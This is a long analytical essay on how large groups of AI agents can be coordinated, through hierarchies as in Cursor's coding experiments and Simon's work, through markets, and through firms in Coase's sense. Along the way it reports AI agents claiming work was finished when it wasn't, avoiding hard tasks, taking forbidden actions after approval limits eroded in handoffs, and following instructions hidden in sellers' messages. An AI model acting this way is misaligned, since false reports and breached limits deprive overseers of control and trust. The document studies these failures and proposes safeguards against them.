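Limits on what agents may do seem especially fragile. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied tasks in which a reviewer had correctly found that an action lacked a required approval. Another agent then wrote a handoff for the agent that would act. When the handoff went through several simulated rounds of summarising, the requirement lost its force in 97% of cases, and the acting agent chose the forbidden action in 32%. Handoffs that left the problem to someone else led to forbidden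 actions in 61% of cases. Often the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but presented it as a formality.

In a set of damaged handoffs, restoring the full description of the requirement reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85% to zero. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the goal survives each handoff while the user's limits weaken and drop out. Williamson's single figure for control does not distinguish between losing the goal and losing the limits. A designer should therefore have the software pass limits down word for word, so that no superior can shorten them, and give no agent wider authority than its superior has.

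### Which goals can be divided

A hierarchy works only if the parts of a goal don't depend on one another too much. In *The architecture of complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible.

His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out within hours, but the whole building takes days. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently. In the long run, a room affects the others only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

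Like those thermometers, a superior's reports from its subordinates are enough if the details of one part hardly affect the others. Suppose that each of the 10,000 workers needs one fact a day from another worker chosen at random. About 90% of these questions go to a different one of the ten main branches, so around 9,000 a day have to pass through the top agent. If only one question in a thousand leaves its branch, the top agent handles ten a day. A hierarchy therefore does little for a distributed sort, in which any agent may need data from any other, but it suits a search for the largest number, in which each group reports only its own largest.

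Building in finished parts also limits the work lost to an interruption. Simon imagined two watchmakers building watches of 1,000 pieces. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces and combines those into larger units, so an interruption costs him only the current unit. With a 1% chance of interruption at each piece, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long, but course notes from MIT point out that the correct figure is about 2,000. AI agents also crash or run out of context partway through a job, so a superior should divide work into pieces that remain useful if the next one fails.

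In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers thought Simon was a little optimistic about connections that cut across a hierarchy. Their effects are nonlinear and hard to predict, so a small connection can matter a lot. In a large program, for example, one misspelled name in a shared file can stop every part from working. Before dividing the work, a designer can look for such connections by listing what each part needs from the others.

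### Cursor's coding experiments

The most detailed account of building a hierarchy of AI agents comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Its engineer Wilson Lin tried to get many agents to write a web browser together. His *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported early results in January 2026, and his *Towards self-driving codebases* then described the designs in more detail. Cursor was reporting on its own product, so its claims of success need outside checks. Its account of what failed is easier to believe, because the company had little to gain from inventing failures.

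One agent working alone lost track of the plan and kept declaring success too early. Lin then gave many agents equal roles and a shared file in which they claimed tasks. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two would claim the same task. But they held locks too long, forgot to release them, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did the work of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting.

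Next, Lin removed the locks. Agents could read the file freely, and the software rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the overhead but didn't solve the more serious problem that agents avoided hard tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

Lin therefore introduced separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor made sure workers carried it out, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change when someone discovered a problem halfway through.

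In the next version, the executor also did the planning and could change course at any time. It began to pause at random, do the work itself, refuse to create more than a few tasks, and claim that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs: planning, researching, assigning tasks, reviewing code, editing, merging results and judging progress.

The final design gave each agent less to do. A root planner was responsible for the whole goal but wrote no code. It could hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which could do the same. Each worker completed one task on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers. It then sent a report to the planner that had requested the task, covering what it had done, what it had found and any concerns. As reports came in, planners could create new tasks in response.

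This system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) an hour. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, in separate hierarchies of about 300. One hierarchy that Lin showed him had 9 planners and 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 per planner. The project had nearly 30,000 commits in total. Even if all of them were made in that week, the average would be below 180 an hour, far below the peak rate.

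### Why Cursor removed a role and tolerated errors

An earlier version also had an integrator, an agent that checked every worker's changes and merged them into the shared code. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck. At 1,000 commits an hour, a single integrator has 3.6 seconds for each. Lin removed the role and let workers merge their own changes. This worked because most commits didn't conflict, which Lin attributes to planners giving workers tasks with little overlap.

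Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could halt the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in one another's way. Suppose one commit in 100 contains an error. At 1,000 commits an hour, a new error appears every six minutes. If everyone then waits five minutes for the fix, the group works for only six minutes in every eleven. Without the rule, the other workers carry on while one fixes the error. According to Lin, the number of errors stayed small and steady. He recommends keeping a separate version for release, which an agent cleans up regularly.

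Outsiders found more errors than that description suggests. Two days after Cursor's announcement, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026) checked the 100 most recent commits for *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. None of them compiled cleanly, so the code needed fixes before it could become a working program. A week later, Willison watched Lin's browser display Wikipedia and CNN usably, if slowly, with JavaScript switched off. Tolerating errors may have kept the agents busy, but somebody still had to produce a working version.

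The same critic then built a basic browser in three days with a single AI agent. It had 20,000 lines of code, while Cursor's had about 1.6 million. Willison (2026) tried it and reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed his website almost correctly. The two projects differed in scope, and a skilled programmer guided the single agent throughout. Still, the comparison shows that the amount of code is a poor measure of what a hierarchy has achieved.

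### The later version

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Lin compared an improved agent system with the old one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. Lin tested them on a large set of database queries that the agents hadn't seen. After four hours, the new system answered 73% to 85% correctly, depending on the models used, and the old one 11% to 77%. Every version of the new system eventually reached 100%.

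The clearest difference was in duplicated and conflicting work. With the same model, Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one. It also had more than 70,000 conflicts, where agents had made incompatible changes, before Lin paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. The old system created three separate packages for SQL, a database query language, because planners didn't know about one another's work.

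Most of the improvements were rules and records added to the hierarchy. Planners now had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches decided the same question. They recorded the decisions in shared documents, which the code referenced. A neutral agent settled conflicts between workers. This brought back part of the integrator's job, but the new agent handled only changes that clashed instead of every change.

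Planners and workers also didn't need equally capable models. The job cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles, but $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker. The workers accounted for $411 of that $1,339.

Lin suspects that the hierarchy helps mainly by keeping each agent's context small, and less by letting agents work in parallel, and compares this to Ronald Coase's argument that coordination costs push organisations into tiers. The experiment doesn't test Lin's explanation directly, because the old system also separated planners from workers. SQLite's code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training, and both systems may do worse on an unfamiliar program. That doesn't explain why the new system beat the old one, since both used the same models.

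### When a hierarchy does worse

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion after more than 25,000 runs with 4 to 256 agents. The groups wrote solutions to tasks such as planning a security overhaul, and a separate language model graded the solutions from 0.25 to 1. The table shows the scores for the main ways of organising a group.

| Arrangement | How it works | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
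|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns every role at the start, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, see all earlier results and choose their own roles | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce their intended roles, then all work at once | 0.510 | not given |
| Shared | Agents choose roles at the same moment, knowing only who did what in earlier tasks | 0.503 | not given |

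The fixed order beat central control by 14% in the groups of 16, and full autonomy by 44% in the groups of 8. Central control also beat full autonomy by 27% in the groups of 8, which agrees with Cursor's results. Agents without any structure duplicated one another's roles, much as Cursor's equal agents failed to divide up the browser.

Dochkina's coordinator was also a weak form of hierarchy. It planned once, before the work began, and couldn't change the plan. Cursor had found this kind of planning too rigid, and the planners in its final design received reports and adjusted the work. Agents in the sequential groups had a similar advantage because they could see what others had already finished.

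The fixed order works as long as each agent can read everything that came before. The second agent reads one result, the third reads two, and so on, so the number of readings equals the number of pairs of agents, which is 120 for 16 agents and nearly 50 million for 10,000. The agents also have to take turns, so at one minute each, 16 agents finish in 16 minutes and 10,000 take almost a week. A written plan fits into one agent's context, but a million lines of code don't. Both findings can therefore be true, with sequences suiting small groups on compact tasks and hierarchies suiting goals that involve more material than one agent can read.

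Dochkina found no gain from using more than 64 agents. Groups of 64 scored 0.964, and groups of 256 scored 0.967 at 4.6 times the cost. But these were the easiest tasks, and the scores were so close to the maximum that extra agents could add little. In the largest groups, about 45% of the agents did nothing. This is a good reason not to add agents to an easy task, but it doesn't show that 64 is a limit for a large program.

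The effect of letting agents choose their own roles also depends on the model. In another test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better with self-chosen roles than with fixed ones, while GLM-5 did almost 10% worse. All the scores depend on the grading model, which may favour longer answers.

A designer could combine the two arrangements, with planners dividing the goal and small teams working in sequence on each part. Neither Lin nor Dochkina reports testing this.

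### Signs of failure

A queue at one role is the easiest problem to spot. In the simplest queueing model, where tasks arrive at random, a role that is busy for a share *ρ* of the time has an average of *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) tasks waiting or in progress. The average is 1 task when the role is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. An operator should therefore act well before a role is fully busy, by splitting the role, adding agents to it, or sending it only the cases that need it.

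Drift from the original instruction is harder to see, because each agent's work can look reasonable. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as an agent putting the objective of its own role above the overall goal. To detect drift, an operator can compare the briefs that reach the workers with the original instruction, especially its limits. Checking only the final action isn't enough. When Sun and colleagues told agents to check for authorisation before acting, forbidden actions almost disappeared, but 95% of the handoffs were still faulty. The problem may also lie in the original instruction. Cursor's agents used existing software libraries in a browser they were supposed to write from scratch, because nobody had told them which libraries to avoid. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which solved the problem.

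Duplicate work can look like high productivity, as it did in Cursor's old system, which averaged more than one conflict per commit. Warning signs include a rising number of conflicts, files that many agents keep changing, and several components that do the same job. Adding workers would only increase the duplication until the planners settle which branch of the hierarchy decides each question.

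## Coordinating through prices and markets

In a market, each agent decides for itself what to make, buy and sell, instead of having a planner decide for it, as workers did in Cursor's hierarchy. The agents' decisions fit together because everyone responds to the same prices.

The classic account of coordination through prices is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), who argued that the facts an economy depends on are never all in one place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just become free. A central office can't use such facts well, because it works from statistics that lump together things that differ in quality and location. Hayek concluded that people on the spot should make the decisions, but that they also need to know enough about everyone else's situation to fit their decisions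 to it.

In Hayek's example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. Most users of tin need to know only that it has become scarcer, not why or where, and a higher price is enough to make them use less. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too, so the adjustment spreads to people who have never thought about tin. Hayek compared producers who follow prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

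### A tin shortage in numbers

Suppose that only two firms buy tin and that neither knows the other exists. The table shows the most each would pay per tonne.

| | Uses with no good substitute | Uses with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Canner in Portugal | 4 tonnes at $50,000 | 6 tonnes at $24,000 |
| Solder maker in Japan | 8 tonnes at $60,000 | 2 tonnes at $28,000 |

At $20,000 a tonne, the two firms together buy 20 tonnes, which is all the mines produce. Then a mine floods and output falls to 12 tonnes. The price rises to, say, $30,000, where the firms want only 12 tonnes between them. The canner puts some of its food in glass jars and buys 4 tonnes. The solder maker changes one of its products and buys 8.

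The firms have given up the uses they valued least, at a loss of 6 × $24,000 + 2 × $28,000 = $200,000. An official who knew only the size of the shortage might have cut each firm's supply by 4 tonnes. That would have cost the canner $96,000 and the solder maker $176,000, or $272,000 in total. To keep the loss to $200,000, the official would have needed the whole table. A real table would have thousands of rows, and some would change every day.

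Now suppose that a battery maker starts looking for 8 tonnes and will pay up to $40,000 a tonne, but no mine floods. At $30,000, the three firms want 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 tonnes, which again matches the supply. The canner and the solder maker see the same price as before and make the same changes, although the cause is different.

Maskin, in *Eric Maskin on mechanism design for the market*, gives the general form of this argument. Let *b*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) be buyer *i*'s benefit from *x*ᵢ units and *c*ⱼ(*y*ⱼ) producer *j*'s cost of making *y*ⱼ units. Society does best when total benefit minus total cost is as large as possible and supply equals demand. At a price *p*, each buyer keeps buying until one more unit is worth only *p*, and each producer keeps producing until one more unit costs *p*:

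*b*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = *p* = *c*ⱼ′(*y*ⱼ)

Every buyer's last unit is then worth the same, so moving a unit from one buyer to another can't raise the total. The argument assumes that each extra unit is worth less to a buyer and costs more to make.

### Shared rules and private goals

In his later books, especially *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79), Hayek argued that members of a large society share rules, such as those of property and contract, but not aims. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he contrasted this with the small band, whose members pursued common aims that they could all see. He thought people still have the instincts of the band and wrongly expect a whole society to have a common purpose. He also warned against the opposite mistake of running families and other small groups by the rules of the market.

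The main difference between a market and a camp of 30 people is that people in a market don't have to share goals. The canner and the solder maker can trade even if they disapprove of each other's products. A newcomer has to accept the market's rules but doesn't have to help with common goals, as a newcomer to the camp would, so it is much easier for a market to grow.

The tradeoff is that nobody can direct a market toward a goal. Lin could instruct a root planner to build a browser, but someone who wants one from a market has to offer money for it, and the result depends on who finds the offer worth taking. People in the camp notice when someone hasn't eaten, but nobody in a market is responsible for noticing.

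An old objection to markets is that they serve purchasing power rather than need. The tin table shows what each firm would pay, which depends partly on how rich its customers are. If the canner sells cheap food to poor people and the solder goes into expensive toys, the higher price moves tin from the food to the toys. Using prices still saves $72,000, but that figure counts a rich customer's dollar and a poor customer's dollar as equal. Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) estimates that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below its average for the previous five years. Millions died because rice had become too expensive for rural labourers. Other scholars dispute the supply figures, but few deny that purchasing power determined who starved.

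Hayek accepted that a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum income outside the market. That would help the canner's customers without anyone setting the price of tin.

Producers in a market also have no financial reason to limit harms that have no price. Suppose a smelter earns $5,000 on each tonne of tin and does $8,000 of damage to a river that nobody owns. It keeps smelting, even though each tonne causes a net loss of $3,000 to everyone taken together. A charge of $8,000 a tonne would stop it, but somebody has to measure the damage and collect the money. Maskin (2015) notes that an ordinary market will typically provide too little of the benefits that people can enjoy without paying, as with the farmers' canal.

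### How few numbers a price system needs

Hayek described how little people need to know to coordinate through prices, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz later found a way to measure this. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) recounts the long dispute over central planning to which Hurwicz was responding. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that a socialist planner could reproduce the results of a market, while Hayek and Ludwig von Mises held that the planner would lack the necessary information.

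Hurwicz's measure of communication is roughly the number of separate quantities in a message announced to all agents. Each agent accepts or rejects the message by looking only at its own wants and resources. Unanimous acceptance must prove that the proposed allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

In a market with *N* agents and *L* goods, the message consists of prices and trades. One good serves as money, which leaves *L* − 1 prices. Each agent's trades in *L* − 1 goods determine how much money it pays or receives. The last agent's trades follow from everyone else's, because total purchases must equal total sales. The message therefore contains

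(*L* − 1) + (*N* − 1)(*L* − 1) = *N*(*L* − 1)

numbers. For 1,000 agents and 10 goods, that is 9,000 numbers, and each agent has to look at only nine prices and its own trades. A planner who wanted to know how much one agent valued every combination of 0 to 10 units of each good would need 11¹⁰ numbers, or about 26 billion. The market's message also grows slowly. One more agent adds nine numbers to it, but adds 1,000 pairs to a group that coordinates by talking.

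Hurwicz and, in 1974, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter showed that no method can verify an efficient allocation with a smaller message than the price system uses. In 1982 James Jordan showed that the price system is the only method that achieves this minimum without leaving any agent worse off than if it hadn't traded. Nisan and Segal (2006) explain in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that these results hold for "classical convex economies", where goods are divisible and mixtures are at least as good as extremes. The theorems also exclude methods that pack several numbers into one using a code in which a tiny error would ruin the message.

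The theorems leave two practical problems unsolved. One is how to find the right prices, which the announcer in Hurwicz's set-up already knows. The natural method of raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus can fail, because Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that in some simple economies it makes prices cycle forever. The other problem is that an agent may gain by pretending to want less than it does. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that allowing for such incentives generally requires a larger message.

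### Goods that agents need together

Prices can also fail when agents need goods in combination. Suppose there are two servers for rent. Agent A needs both for its job and would pay 10 for the pair, but nothing for only one. Agent B needs one server and would pay 6 for either. The best use is to give both to A, since that is worth 10, while giving one to B is worth 6. To keep B from renting a server, each must cost at least 6. But then the pair costs at least 12 and A won't rent it, so no pair of prices leads to the best use.

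A separate price for the pair solves this problem. If each server costs 7 alone and the pair costs 9, A rents both and B rents neither. Two goods then require three prices. With *L* goods, there are 2^*L* − 1 possible bundles, so 10 goods require 1,023 prices and 30 goods require more than a billion.

Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure certain to find the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. For indivisible goods, this can mean a price for every bundle. The problem remains even if all agents are honest, because it comes from the amount of information they must communicate. Accepting a slightly worse result doesn't solve it either. Even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as a single lot takes an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods.

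Nisan and Segal show that exact efficiency can take exponential communication even when each extra item adds less value than the one before, not just when goods are valuable only together, like the servers. Ordinary prices are sure to work only under a stricter condition, roughly that raising the price of one item never makes an agent want less of another. Identical items require much less communication. Finding the best way to share *L* of them may still require communicating *L* numbers, but getting within any chosen percentage of the best takes communication that grows only with the logarithm of *L*.

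These are worst cases, and governments sell radio licences in auctions that allow bids on combinations. Still, the proof helps a designer decide what to trade. Interchangeable units such as hours of computing suit a market well, but the parts of a large program don't, because the value of each depends on the others. The designer can sometimes avoid this problem by selling a finished bundle, as a firm does when it sells a car rather than its 10,000 parts, but somebody then has to put the bundle together by other means, such as a hierarchy.

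### Traders who bid at random

Even when suitable prices exist, traders might need intelligence to find them. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested this with traders that had none.

Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that he and Gode found the result by accident. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on automated trading, Sunder taught a course in which students traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. The students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Gode wrote a single line of code that picked prices at random. A market of twelve copies captured about 99% of the possible gains, as much as the students had. They spent months looking for an error in their software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

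The traders used a continuous double auction, in which anyone can call out a price at any time and a trade happens as soon as a buyer's bid meets a seller's asking price. Each buyer knew only what a unit was worth to it, and each seller knew only its own cost. Ladley (2012) reports in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that the programs picked whole numbers between 1 and 200. Some could name any price in that range. Others had to follow a no-loss rule, under which buyers never bid above their value and sellers never asked for less than their cost. The table shows the percentage of the possible gains from trade that each kind of trader captured in five markets with different values and costs.

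| Market | Random, no rule | Random, no-loss rule | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

On average, the random traders captured 78% without the rule and 99% with it, and the humans captured 98%.

The rule prevents trades that destroy value, such as the sale of a unit that costs the seller 90 to a buyer who values it at 60. The auction also raises the total gain from trade. As *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) explains, buyers with higher values tend to bid higher and so trade first. For example, suppose one seller has a unit that cost nothing and asks for a random price between 0 and 10. One buyer values the unit at 10 and the other at 4, and each bids a random amount up to that value. All three keep drawing new prices until the higher bid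 meets the asking price. The buyer who values the unit less gets it only about one time in ten, so on average the three traders capture 94% of the possible gain.

Efficiency depends heavily on repeated attempts. If the three traders can each name only one price, they fail to trade almost half the time and capture just 49% of the possible gains from trade. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* found in a fuller model that the no-loss rule is no longer enough when traders can't keep drawing new prices. Learning then improves efficiency sharply, but it slightly reduces efficiency when traders can redraw.

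### What the random traders prove

Critics have mostly attacked Gode and Sunder's claim that prices also converged to the level where supply equals demand. Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* showed that random traders' average price can be far from that level when supply and demand are asymmetric. Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* found that the random traders' prices typically varied five times as much within a trading period as human traders' did. A program with simple learning came very close to the humans. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites a later analysis of the debate that sides with Gode and Sunder. Still, prices as unstable as the random traders' would be of little use to Hayek's canner, who has to plan production around them.

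Gjerstad and Shachat also object that the no-loss rule isn't a rule of the market. A market can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but it can't stop them from paying more than an item is worth to them, because that value is private. The rule therefore assumes a little good sense in the traders. Sunder replies that the rule demands so little that it is hard to distinguish from a requirement that traders settle their debts.

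The experiment shows that traders need very little skill to capture the gains from trade, and it remains the clearest evidence that an institution can provide most of the coordination. But the critics are right that the no-loss rule belongs to the traders rather than the market, so the experiment doesn't show that a market works whatever its members do. This distinction matters less for AI agents, because an operator who knows what a purchase is worth can have the software reject any higher bid, which makes the no-loss rule part of the institution.

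More skilled traders can even make a market less efficient. In a 1990 tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, the winner among 30 trading programs waited while others negotiated, then traded when a bid and an asking price were close. This strategy was profitable as long as others negotiated. When the organisers let successful programs multiply, the waiting programs became the majority and efficiency fell.

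These were all markets for a single good. Ladley mentions a later study in which efficiency dropped when traders took part in several linked markets. That is a serious limitation for a supply chain of AI agents, where a trader that buys parts in one market has to sell the product in another.

### From task announcements to an economy of agents

Computer scientists have used markets to divide up work since 1980, when Reid Smith published the contract net protocol. An agent with a task becomes its manager and announces it to the others. The announcement includes a description of the task, the eligibility requirements, what a bid should contain, and a deadline. Agents that are free and suitable send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the best bidder. The contractor can split the task and announce the parts in the same way, so one agent can be a manager and a contractor at once.

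Smith's bids described an agent's capabilities, such as the position of its sensors, and didn't have to include a price. The manager still needs some way to compare bids. The eligibility condition reduces the number of messages. If 10,000 agents each announce one task to all the others, they read about 100 million announcements in total. If the software delivers each announcement only to the 20 agents eligible for that task, they read 200,000.

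*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes Economy of Minds, a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute that adds money to this idea. At each stage of a task, the agents estimate how useful they would be and bid virtual money for the right to act. Agents whose actions help complete the task earn money, which gives them more opportunities to act later. Those that keep taking useless actions lose money, and the system may eventually remove them.

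Only the finished task earns a reward, but agents that help at an early stage have to be paid too. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, a design from the 1990s, is one way to do this. Agents bid for the right to act next, and the highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Suppose a correct answer earns 10. A planner bids 2 for the first move, a solver pays the planner 5 to take over, and a checker pays the solver 8 and collects the 10. The planner and the solver each make 3, and the checker makes 2. If the plan were useless, nobody would pay much to continue from it, and the planner would lose money.

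The Harvard researchers tested groups of 10 to 17 agents on mathematics, finance, scientific research, chip design and running distributed computer systems. On a set of maths problems, a group of specialised agents built on the Llama 3.1 model started with 15.9% accuracy and reached 57% after practice. A single agent built on the same model scored 51.9%. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the design, such as the auction.

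The market clearly helped the group organise itself, since the agents and their model were there from the start. The case for using a group instead of a single agent is weaker, because the group scored far below the single agent at first and only five points above it at the end, and several agents may use more computing than one. The team plans to compare the alternatives with equal computing budgets.

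Economy of Minds also differs from the kind of market Hayek described. Its designers decide what counts as success, and its agents have no wants of their own to spend money on, so prices serve a group goal. This avoids the usual problem of directing a market toward a chosen goal, but it works only if the designers can check whether a task has been done.

### When AI agents buy for people

Agents that shop for different people bring different goals to a market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study this. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or home repairs, and businesses' agents answered their questions and made offers. A typical experiment had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers knew what each customer wanted and would pay, so they could calculate how good a deal the customer's agent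 had found.

The best models came close to the best possible result, but only when the search tool gave them the right businesses to choose from. They often did worse with more search results. Many agents contacted only a few businesses and accepted the first reasonable offer. All the models favoured the first proposal, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as quality. Some models also fell for false claims or for instructions hidden in a seller's messages.

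This bias would harm a market more than random bidding does. Gode and Sunder's auction selects the best price even though no trader looks for it. In the Microsoft market, a buyer's agent has to compare the offers, so a business with a better or cheaper service gains little if its offer arrives second. Businesses would then spend their money on answering faster. A designer could have the software collect offers until a deadline and show them in random order. Ladley reports that collecting all the bids before any trade made Gode and Sunder's auctions more efficient, though prices took longer to emerge. Designers would need to test whether this removes the bias in AI agents, because an agent might still accept the first offer on the list.

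### Mistakes that don't cancel out

Occasional bad purchases by AI agents might not matter much to the market as a whole. In standard theory, more traders make a price more informative. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) summarises results showing that, as the number of traders in a double auction grows, prices eventually reflect all their private information. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' mistakes leave prices undistorted if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average zero. Otherwise, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

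A short calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose that each of *N* agents misjudges what a product is worth to its user, with a typical error of *σ*, and that the price follows the average judgement. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the typical error in the average is

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

With *σ* = $10 and 10,000 independent agents, the price is typically off by 10 cents. If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.25, it is typically off by $5, as much as if only four independent agents had taken part. Adding a million more agents would hardly change this. Correlations of this kind are likely when many agents run on the same model. If that model is also biased towards a particular shop or brand, the errors don't average out to zero, and the price moves by the full amount of the bias.

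Users would take the higher price as a sign of scarcity. In the tin example, the canner would switch to glass jars even though no mine had flooded. A designer can test for this by giving agents built on different models the same shopping tasks and checking whether they err in the same direction.

Hadfield and Koh discuss other ways prices can mislead. One is that sellers' pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Another comes from a theoretical model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't tell well-functioning machines from "mutant" ones that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over until machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. The model is extreme, but every trade in it is voluntary, and prices fail because they can't reflect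 a difference that buyers don't see.

### Virtual agent economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose designing markets for AI agents in advance. They call these markets sandbox economies, whether people design them or they emerge on their own. They also classify them by permeability, or how easily money and goods pass between them and the human economy. They expect a large, highly permeable economy to emerge by default, so a crash among the agents could spread to people's savings and jobs.

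One proposal would address the objection about purchasing power by giving every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for scarce resources such as computing. Tomašev and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources in an auction with equal budgets. They also suggest "mission economies", in which rewards steer agents towards a shared aim such as a scientific discovery. Such missions would restore some of the common purpose that Hayek thought a large order had to do without, but somebody would have to choose them and judge the results.

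Equal budgets wouldn't ensure equal results. Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments in which some AI agents got much better deals than others, so a user with a better model would get more for the same money.

The rules would also have to define who counts as a participant. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated 16 provider agents, an exact copy of each one's skills, and 8 customers with 64 tasks. Under one set of rules, each copy was a new supplier with its own account, which made 40 participants. Under another, the original provider licensed the copied skill and kept the payment, which made 24. The agents completed the same work in the same time under both sets of rules. But if every participant received an equal budget, the first set would give providers twice as much money in total as the second, and an operator could get as much money as it wanted by making more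 copies.

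## Choosing between a small team, a hierarchy and a market

Someone who puts a thousand AI agents on a job has to decide whether the agents should talk it over, take orders or trade with one another. Economists have studied the choice between orders and trade since the 1930s, when Ronald Coase asked why an economy that runs on prices has firms.

### Why firms exist, and why there are so many

Coase (1937) observed in *The Nature of the Firm* that a worker usually changes departments because a manager orders it, not because a price has changed. Yet a firm could run its departments on prices. A department store's management, for example, can allot the floor space or let the departments bid for it.

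In *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase recalled his explanation for why firms exist, which was that they can avoid the transaction costs of using prices. A firm replaces many separate contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This helps most when the buyer can't yet say what the work will be. A wholesaler can hire someone to deal with whatever arrives on Monday, but would struggle to buy that work as a list of separate services.

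Coase then had to explain why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He thought that each additional transaction costs more to organise as a firm grows, and that its managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs as much as carrying it out on the market or having another firm organise it.

Suppose buying a task on the market costs $12 in searching, negotiating and checking, and organising the *n*th task inside the firm costs $2 + $0.01*n*. The firm does 1,000 tasks itself and buys the rest. The table shows what happens when technology makes coordination cheaper.

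| Change | Tasks inside the firm |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Market costs halve | 400 |
| Internal costs halve | 2,200 |
| Both halve | 1,000 |

Coase argued that the telephone would shrink firms if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising work within firms. It is similarly uncertain how AI agents will affect the size of firms. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, which favours markets, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare.

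Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to favour central control. It can turn what only a local manager knew, such as the tastes of nearby customers, into data that headquarters can copy, and it lets headquarters process much more data. In their model, *N* similar managers each run a branch, and headquarters can keep track of *K* branches. Joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort by *λ*, and a manager without headquarters could obtain a share *α* of that effort's ordinary value. Once knowledge can move, central ownership is certain to produce more if

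*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

If headquarters can follow 50 of 100 branches and *α* = 0.2, *λ* has to exceed 2.4. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, *λ* only has to exceed 1.2. Most of their evidence concerns older technology. For example, the share of US retail sales and jobs in single-store businesses fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. It is still unclear whether AI agents will cut internal costs or market costs more.

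### How large one purposeful organisation can get

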